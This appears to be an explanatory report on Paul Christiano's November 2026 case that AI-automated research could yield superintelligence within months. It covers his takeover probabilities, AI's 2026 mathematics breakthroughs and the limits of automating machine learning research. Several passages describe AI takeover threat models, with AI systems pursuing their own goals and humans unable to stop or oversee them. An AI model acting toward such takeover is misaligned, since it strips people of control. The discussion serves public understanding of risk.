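# Paul Christiano's November 2026 argument that AI-driven research could bring superintelligence within months

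## What did Christiano claim in November 2026?

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He argued in three public lectures in Toronto and a long podcast interview in November 2026 that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces better AI systems, and that machines much better than humans at almost everything could follow within months. He put the chance of this happening within a year at about one in three, if development does not slow down.

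Christiano's claim drew attention partly because of his background. According to TIME, he joined the AI company OpenAI in 2017 and left four years later to set up the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley. At OpenAI he helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and that made modern chatbots practical. He was later technical director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, according to his biography in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, and the foundation's safety and security committee. On the podcast in November, he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI board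 member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

### The terms of the argument

Compute is the amount of calculation that computers perform. AI developers use some of it to train models (training compute) and some to test research ideas before a final training run (experiment compute). Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that get more capability from the same compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress, so a developer with four times the training compute and methods that are three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

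AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce better AI models. AI R&D automation means that AI systems do a growing share of this work in place of people, and full automation is the point at which they can do all of it. Forecasters also talk about a "superhuman AI researcher", which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, explains as a system that can take over AI research but not necessarily every other kind of office work. Superintelligence is a broader term for AI that is much better than humans at almost everything. Christiano adds that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling such systems.

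Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps getting faster, so that years of progress fit into months. The first can happen without the second, though people often conflate them. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, AI systems could go on improving their successors indefinitely at a falling rate. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research group Forethought, says the key question is whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate even with compute held fixed (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*). This is the right test for a claim about months, since new chip factories and data centers take years to build. Over a few months, most of the extra progress would have to come from better algorithms.

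### From the September statement to the podcast

Christiano had published the core of the case two months before the lectures. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, Christiano (2026) wrote that automated AI R&D could lead to a very rapid acceleration very soon. He pointed to OpenAI's prediction that AI might be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. His personal forecast was much vaguer, saying it could "easily take anywhere from several months to several years."

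He then argued that once AI systems do all the research, every improvement in training or algorithms would directly raise the number and quality of the researchers available for the next improvement. This feedback loop could slow because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones (diminishing returns), or because even a very large staff of automated researchers would have to wait for experiments to run (compute bottlenecks). Christiano called the existing evidence very uncertain, but thought it suggested that the loop might overcome both obstacles. In that case, six months of full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the 2017 network design used in today's language models. He believed that this would result in superintelligence.

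Christiano left open how long it would take to reach full automation. He estimated that superintelligence would follow around six months after that, if the explosion happens at all. People who quote him as saying that superintelligence is "months away" tend to merge these two periods.

In October he told a group of journalists, including one from the Canadian technology site BetaKit, that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, let alone understand. People would then have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). This affects the pace of development as well as its safety, because a developer who insists on human review of each step loses some of the speed that automation offers.

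The Hinton Lectures followed on 9, 10 and 11 November at the John W. H. Bassett Theatre in Toronto. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, hosted them. The first evening was about alignment, the second about staying in control of self-improving AI, and the third about governance.

Christiano opened the first lecture with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge on Earth as humans are today, and in which a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, gives the passage at length, including this definition. Christiano also saw meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months, which Field (2026),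 in *'Sock puppets'*, also reports. He said the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people who follow it closely. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, dates this lecture to the Tuesday, but Wells and the organiser's programme both put it on Monday 9 November.

In his second lecture, on Tuesday 10 November, Christiano said that AI's current pace of progress cannot last indefinitely, but that there is "really no evidence that that slowdown will occur in the next four years." He thought it "reasonably likely" that progress would continue for another ten years before any slowdown, and said that recursive self-improvement could also cause rapid acceleration. BetaKit reported these remarks on 11 November, the day of the third lecture.

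Much of Christiano's November case rests on a comparison he also made in that lecture. AI had produced a surge of mathematical results in October, which he argued surpassed the previous decade of advances. He called it a warning shot for many people and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning.

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, released on 16 November, Christiano said there was a reasonable chance of superintelligence in a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His main short-term worry was that AI development is increasingly automated, which quickly raises both the quality and the quantity of the labor that goes into AI R&D (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He called it an urgent priority to find out whether the world is three, six or 12 months away from AI that could overthrow a government. He argued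 that nobody can currently rule out the shorter intervals, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of three months, and that this uncertainty alone is an emergency.

On the podcast, Christiano also cited METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how far they speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published eleven days earlier, found that capabilities at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, were rising roughly twice as fast as before. Constantin reports that Christiano named this finding, along with the mathematics results, when he explained what had changed his view. A chapter of about five and a half minutes covers it under the heading "METR says AI progress doubled, so why is revenue growth slowing?" Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown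 calls* (2026) likewise reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### The probabilities and their conditions

Christiano's estimates concern two different events, and three of them hold only under a stated condition.

| Occasion | Event | Period | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, 9 September | Loss of control over AI | One year | 4% | None (all things considered) |
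| Statement, 9 September | Loss of control over AI | Three years | 15% | None (all things considered) |
| First lecture, 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | "High" | None |
| First lecture, 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | About a coin flip | Development continues as fast as possible |
| Podcast, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None |
| Podcast, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Significantly more than 10% | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much |
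| Podcast, 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | About one third | Development does not slow |

Christiano's one third estimate assumes that nobody slows down, while his 10% estimate is for the world as he expects it, in which somebody might. Dividing the 10% by the one third gives about 30%, but because the assumptions differ, that is not his probability of takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year. His takeover estimate on the same assumption as the one third is "significantly more than 10%", and he did not say how much more.

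"Slowing" also has two meanings here. In the second lecture, Christiano saw no evidence that progress would slow on its own in the next four years. The condition on the one-third figure concerns people choosing to slow down. He was less pessimistic about this than BetaKit's headline might suggest. He told Patel it was "pretty likely" that the process would need slowing in some way, and he wanted developers to halt work on their training algorithms until they could protect that work from theft.

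In September, Christiano described his percentages as a way to state his subjective beliefs and convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is. He explicitly did not claim to have a model that yields precise or stable estimates. The November numbers, which he worded even more loosely ("maybe", "something like", "more like"), are likewise one well-informed person's subjective odds. His estimate of one third also implies a two-thirds chance that superintelligence does not arrive within the year, even if every developer goes at full speed.

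### The argument in six steps

The argument below combines Christiano's claims from the September statement, the second lecture and the podcast, with METR's findings included where he relies on them. He did not present it as a numbered proof.

1. **AI transformed mathematics quickly.** OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of results in about a month, in a field where few people had expected change on that scale so soon.
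2. **Machine learning research resembles mathematics.** What happened in one could therefore happen in the other. Christiano granted that machine learning is "messier" and faces more compute bottlenecks. He set against this that it attracts far more attention and investment, since automating AI research is a major goal of the companies involved.
3. **AI R&D has already sped up.** METR's central estimate is that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it.
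4. **AI causes much of the speedup.** By the same summary, a majority of the acceleration probably comes from AI systems doing AI R&D, as opposed to more chips or more staff.
5. **The effect compounds.** Better models do more and better research, which yields better models. If this feedback outruns diminishing returns and the shortage of experiment compute, progress keeps accelerating.
6. **Superintelligence could follow within months.** After full automation, about six months might be enough for more algorithmic progress than the field has made since 2017.

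The steps are not equally well supported. The surge in mathematics is documented. The speedup at Anthropic is a measurement, but its range is wide and it is hard for outsiders to assess. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The resemblance between mathematics and machine learning is an analogy. Compounding is a conjecture about the future, and Christiano himself called the evidence for it very uncertain.

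The Transformer dates from June 2017, a little over nine years before the September statement. To fit nine years of algorithmic progress into six months, the compounding would have to make progress about eighteen times as fast as the average over that period. METR measured a speedup of about two times, though for overall capabilities, which also reflect growing compute. The comparison is rough, but nobody has yet observed anything near the speed that the last step needs. Christiano claims that full automation would provide the rest of the speedup.

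The case also requires that AI fully automate AI R&D soon, and that full automation then lead to an explosion. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Davidson treats METR's report as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner and a more moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards. If full automation happened without an explosion, AI systems would take over the research and progress would be fast for a while, until diminishing returns slowed it down.

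Under Christiano's six-month figure, superintelligence by November 2027 would require full automation by about May 2027. This falls at the early end of the "several months to several years" he gave in September, which fits with his treating it as a one-in-three possibility rather than the expected outcome. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment, reached a similar date by different reasoning the day after it appeared. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Christiano's one-in-three estimate can be read as a heavily discounted version of the same extrapolation, although he has not broken it into its parts.

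### What changed his mind

For years Christiano was known as a relative moderate on the speed of AI progress. In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", he argued that AI would not leap from modest ability to overwhelming superiority in one step. Before there is AI that is great at improving itself, he reasoned, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and the weaker AI will already have changed the world. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, though growth would be far faster than any in history.

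Christiano took a similar view in his 2023 interview with Patel. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* page described his timelines as "relatively modest", with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy. That is a more demanding milestone than being better than humans at almost everything, so these percentages are not directly comparable to the one third he gave in November 2026. Even so, given his 15% figure for 2030, he was plainly not expecting even odds of the less demanding milestone by 2027.

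The mechanism in the 2018 essay has held up rather well. AI systems that cannot yet run a research programme alone seem to be speeding one up, which is what "mediocre at self-improvement" would look like. The economic half of the prediction looks less likely to come true. World output grows at about 3% a year, so it takes more than two decades to double. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, the economy would not have given anything like the warning that Christiano once expected. A four-year doubling could then come first only if superintelligence took years to raise output. Mowshowitz, who follows these debates closely, says that apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is very close to the one he might have outlined in 2016.

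Christiano said on the podcast that the mathematics results and METR's finding about Anthropic changed how soon he thinks the feedback argument might apply. Both came after the September statement, by which time he had already made the argument in full. He told Patel that the danger had gone from a hypothetical one at some point in the future to a severe one within six to 12 months.

The published percentages changed less than that language suggests. Going from 4% to "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" may not be an increase, because 4% is already slightly closer to 10% than to 1% in proportional terms. The three-year estimates suggest a larger change, from 15% to a "high" risk that becomes a coin flip if development continues at full speed. But the 15% estimate did not assume full-speed development, and Christiano gave no unconditional three-year percentage in the lecture to compare with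 it. He said only that he hopes governments will slow development, and that even then the risk "remains exceptionally high."

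## What did AI achieve in mathematics in 2026?

When Christiano compared October 2026 with the preceding decade of mathematics, he was talking about a run of results that had begun in the summer. The largest came within eleven weeks:

- On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.
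- On 5 October, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened.
- On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated papers on open problems from most areas of mathematics.
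- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it together with Claude, Anthropic's model.

The Riemann proof came four days after Christiano's podcast interview, so it was not part of his evidence.

The 5 October result is an example of an advance that matters more in theory than in practice. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered it to 1.9992, which saves about 1% on a list of a million numbers, before any overheads. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. Computer scientists had used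 the assumption that neither exponent could be lowered to argue that many other problems have no faster solution either, and the result removes the basis for those arguments.

### Where AI stood a year earlier

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recalls that the big news in mid-2025 was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Olympiad problems have known solutions, and AI had achieved little on problems that nobody had solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in the literature (Live in the Future, 2026).

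A more careful test from the same year gives a better baseline. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and did worse in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

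Early in 2026, expectations were still modest. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research organisation Epoch AI that olympiad gold was a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve, though he knew of a few open problems that had been solved with its help. A Quanta Magazine reporter had begun a feature in autumn 2025 expecting AI's impact to be limited. He was surprised by what he found over the winter, but judged that AI had not yet fundamentally changed mathematics.

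In May 2026, an OpenAI chatbot settled the "unit distance" conjecture, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described the result as the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have published had humans done it alone. On 19 July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another decades-old problem, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. Around 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on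 without success.

Judging how good the models were requires knowing how often they failed. Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried that summer. The total is public for a set of 50 open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, of which AI systems had solved three, mostly among the less interesting ones.

The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example of AI's progress. It says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, an infinite set of numbers, all lie on one line. On 10 August, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but had raised the proportion of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that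 the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but Alpöge announced the full proof 102 days after Anthropic's post.

### How the agents solved Navier–Stokes

OpenAI has described its September result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in more detail than most of the others. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out the motion, which makes a singularity hard to construct.

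According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began working on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of them. It used a new internal model, still in training, and ran it as a system of agents, which are copies of the model that each pursue a task by themselves. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Staff gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that require a proof that fluids stay smooth, and others the versions that require a disproof.

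They also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found a singularity in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff. The staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

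The group that succeeded had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. The agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments language models read and write. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that price, Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million.

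GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one, which means verification doesn't depend on anyone's expertise or powers of persuasion. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one they care about.

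According to OpenAI, people chose the problems, worded them, noticed which one was going well and moved ideas between groups. They also had some outside help. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had earlier seen a possible way to produce a singularity in the equations by using the external force that the official problem allows. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach with Alpöge, using Anthropic's models, and by 15 August the two had a singularity for the Euler equations with such a force. Their work was the source of the rumours. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of it before publication, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

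Even without seeing the work, OpenAI had reason to think that a famous problem was within reach, which is useful when deciding where to send thousands of agents. OpenAI's solution also relied on an outside force. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution that did not need one. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this would have been huge news on any other day.

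### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October covered 372 problems in 722 papers. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Häggström (2026), a mathematician who had worked on some of the problems without success in the 1990s, overstated this in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* by describing each paper as solving a famous open problem. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so it got a publishable result on about 9% of them and a full solution on about 6%.

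Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

The cost of a result had fallen a long way. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical one took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes effort had used thousands of times as many tokens, but that problem was much harder than most, so the cost of a given proof had not necessarily fallen by that factor in a month. Still, OpenAI could now produce research-level mathematics in bulk without a swarm of agents for each problem.

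Mathematicians who knew the problems were impressed by the quality of the solutions as well as their number. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. His example suggests that the model is strong partly because it can draw on a wide range of existing techniques and apply them to problems their inventors had not tried them on.

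### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge worked more closely with the AI than OpenAI's staff had. He guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Independent mathematicians ran it through several Lean checkers, and the next day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library, endorsed it.

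No human understands the proof in the ordinary sense. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians would have had no practical way to check the proof without Lean.

AI had only recently become able to write Lean proofs on this scale. In May, Meta researchers published what they presented as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they were full of errors. In early September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents produced a sound Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and on 9 November Anthropic said that it could now do the same in 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine reports. The two times are nearly comparable because the theorem was the same, and the second is about a ninth of the first,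 although the second run may have used more agents or more compute.

### Did October surpass a decade?

BetaKit's report of the lecture does not include Christiano's method for measuring a decade of mathematics. The best available check is djbinder's count, published on LessWrong on 2 December. He ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then looked at when people or AI systems had resolved the top 100. Thirty-two were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

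A problem counts whether someone proves or refutes the conjecture, and whether an AI system worked alone or with a person. For example, Alpöge and Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis together.

By these figures, mathematicians had been resolving fewer than one of the top 100 problems a year on average, and the recent pace was at least 70 times that. October alone is harder to judge because the count covers six months. At the earlier average, a decade would bring about nine resolutions, so October would need to account for about ten of the 32 to exceed that. This seems likely, since Leech and colleagues found that the 6 October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 problems on a different list, of the 500 most important open problems as ranked by AI systems. Measured by famous questions answered, Christiano's claim is therefore probably right, and it understates the progress over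 the whole half-year.

Mentions in papers measure attention, which is related to importance, but problems that are old and have memorable names also tend to get more of it. Most of what mathematicians do in a decade, such as inventing definitions, building theories and working out which questions are worth asking, is not on any such list, and nobody has tried to count it. djbinder himself says that the aim of mathematics is to further our understanding, and a 17-million-line proof adds little to our understanding until someone can explain it.

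Another possibility is that AI is working through a backlog. Mathematicians had left problems open for decades, and a powerful new method applied to all of them at once will solve the ones that suit it, after which the rate should drop. OpenAI's failure on about 90% of the problems it posed in October fits this explanation. But a slightly better model may solve many of those problems, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis between August and November. The count is consistent with both explanations, and another six months of results would help a good deal in telling them apart.

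Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, made up a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that they made up about a fifth of the October release as well (78 of 372). These figures count against a common way of playing down the results, which is to say that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples because a computer can search for them tirelessly. Some of the early headlines encouraged this view, since the Jacobian conjecture fell to a counterexample and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was a disproof.

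### What AI has not done

In November, Quanta Magazine published "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits", an article about elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions of this kind needed to generate all the others, and curves of high rank are extremely rare.

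Before August 2026 the record was a curve of rank at least 29. Human searches had taken years, and Claude beat the record in days, according to Bischoff in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. The mathematician Andrej Dujella's table of records lists a curve of rank at least 31 under the names of Alpöge and Howell (2026), in *Rank ≥ 31*. Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li then took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on 17 October. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) gives 32 independent solutions, and anyone with a computer can check that they satisfy the equation.

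All of this AI-assisted progress used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody has found a fundamentally better one. Mathematicians most want to know whether ranks can grow without limit, and they still disagree about it. More searching cannot settle the question, because neither a higher record nor a long failure to beat the current one would prove whether a limit exists. AI has been excellent at pushing a known method further here but has so far added little to the theory. This is only one area, though, and in Sauer's example models used old techniques in ways that surprised the specialists.

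The results have also yet to bring practical benefits. The October release included a method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, in slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to use the method soon and knows of no direct practical implications of any of the results. He adds that people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful, which usually happens later, after others have absorbed the ideas and found new uses for them.

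Four Millennium problems remained wholly or partly open in late November. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The Hodge conjecture relates shapes defined by equations to the simpler pieces from which they can be built, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture would give a way to find the rank of an elliptic curve. OpenAI had published partial results on the last two.

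## Could machine learning research follow mathematics?

Christiano's argument works only if something like the October surge happens in machine learning, the field that produces AI models. How far his comparison holds depends on why AI became so good at mathematics, which is largely because computers can check the answers.

Developers train models on mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This training is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. When answers are easy to check, thousands of agents can also search for one after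 training and discard the failures.

Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. This is weak evidence against the analogy with mathematics, because Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for the test and could have missed a real change.

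### How the two fields differ

A Lean proof passes or fails, and one that passes stays proved. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A computer can calculate the loss without human help, but developers want a model that is useful and reliable, and automatic scores track this only roughly. In March 2026, for example, METR examined code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

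Feedback is also slower and more expensive in machine learning than in mathematics. A computer can check a short proof in seconds, but testing a machine learning idea usually means training a model, which takes minutes for a tiny model and weeks or months for one at the frontier. OpenAI could fail on about 90% of the problems it tried for its October release because each attempt was cheap, but no company could accept that failure rate for its largest training runs.

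The results are also noisy. Training starts from random numbers, so the same code gives a slightly different loss each time, and a 1% improvement may be luck. Researchers can average over several runs, but halving the noise takes four times as many runs. An agent that tries a thousand variations and keeps the best one will often pick one that did well by luck.

AI researchers can rarely predict from theory which ideas will work, so they depend on experiments in a way that most mathematicians do not. Running more AI agents for longer can be enough to find a proof. In machine learning, the agents also need chips for experiments, and they compete for those chips with each other and with the company's customers. Investment, which Christiano counts in machine learning's favour, buys more chips, but long training runs would still take a long time.

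The two fields are harder to compare on how researchers choose questions. Mathematicians had already written down thousands of open problems, and OpenAI could feed them to a model. Machine learning has no comparable list, but it has the fairly clear standing goal of getting more capability from the same compute. An AI system can pursue that goal without inventing a new field, but it needs to decide which of a very large number of possible changes deserve an expensive test.

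### One idea from first test to final run

The optimizer Muon went through every stage of this process. An optimizer is the rule that changes a network's weights, the numbers it learns, after each batch of training text. Most optimizers adjust each weight separately, but Muon treats a layer's weights as one table and evens out the change across it, so that a few strong patterns do not dominate it.

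Muon came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Today's AI systems can propose many ideas of this kind, and they have been trained on more of the literature than any person has read. But there is no easy way to tell a good idea from a bad one before testing it.

In the contest, a first test of a new optimizer takes little computing power. Anyone can add the optimizer to the training code, run it on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and see whether the model reaches the target loss sooner. AI agents can now handle this whole stage. They write the code, run it, read the result and try again.

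The speedrun's model has 124 million weights. Kimi K2, one of two large Chinese models that later used Muon, has about a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many. An improvement found in a small model can shrink or vanish in a larger one, so researchers repeat the test on a series of larger models and look at the trend. Agents can write the code for these runs and launch them. But the runs get more expensive as the models grow, so there are only a few noisy results, and somebody has to judge whether the trend will continue. Moonshot, the company that built Kimi K2, reported that some of the network's internal scores grew out of control when it used Muon in larger models, and it had to add a correction before the full run.

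Small tests can also undervalue ideas that work better at scale. In its note on the speedrun, METR cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. Such an idea may look unremarkable in a two-minute test, and an agent that keeps only the best performers would discard it.

A company typically does the final training run once. Agents are good at monitoring such runs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks. Using Muon in the final run is a bet, and nobody ever tests it properly, because no company trains a second trillion-weight model with the old optimizer for comparison. People still make these bets. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, its staff set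 the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### What AI agents did in the speedrun

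The speedrun is the best public record of AI and people working on the same machine learning problem. In April 2026, METR published a note on its first 77 records, which 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, about a 31-fold speedup. The note's author used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help classify every record by how original the idea was and where it came from.

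Upgrading a software library counted as a shallow contribution, and an adaptation that needed real expertise counted as moderate. A deep contribution was a new idea or a non-obvious borrowing from another area, and a breakthrough was new research that others adopted widely, like Muon. Shallow and moderate contributions together made training about 21 times as fast, while deep contributions and breakthroughs added a further factor of only about 1.5. Grouping the contributions by origin gives a similar pattern. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries gave a speedup of 6.7 times, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times.

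Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contributors were mostly catching up with published research, but inventions made up a third of the later records. If other areas of AI research develop in the same way, an AI system that is good at applying known ideas would speed up research a lot at first and less later.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person:

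- Hiverge improved the way training was spread across several chips, and adjusted some connections between layers.
- Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one.
- Aster made low-level code use the chips' memory more efficiently.
- Station changed the learning-rate schedule and started training on shorter sequences. It also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

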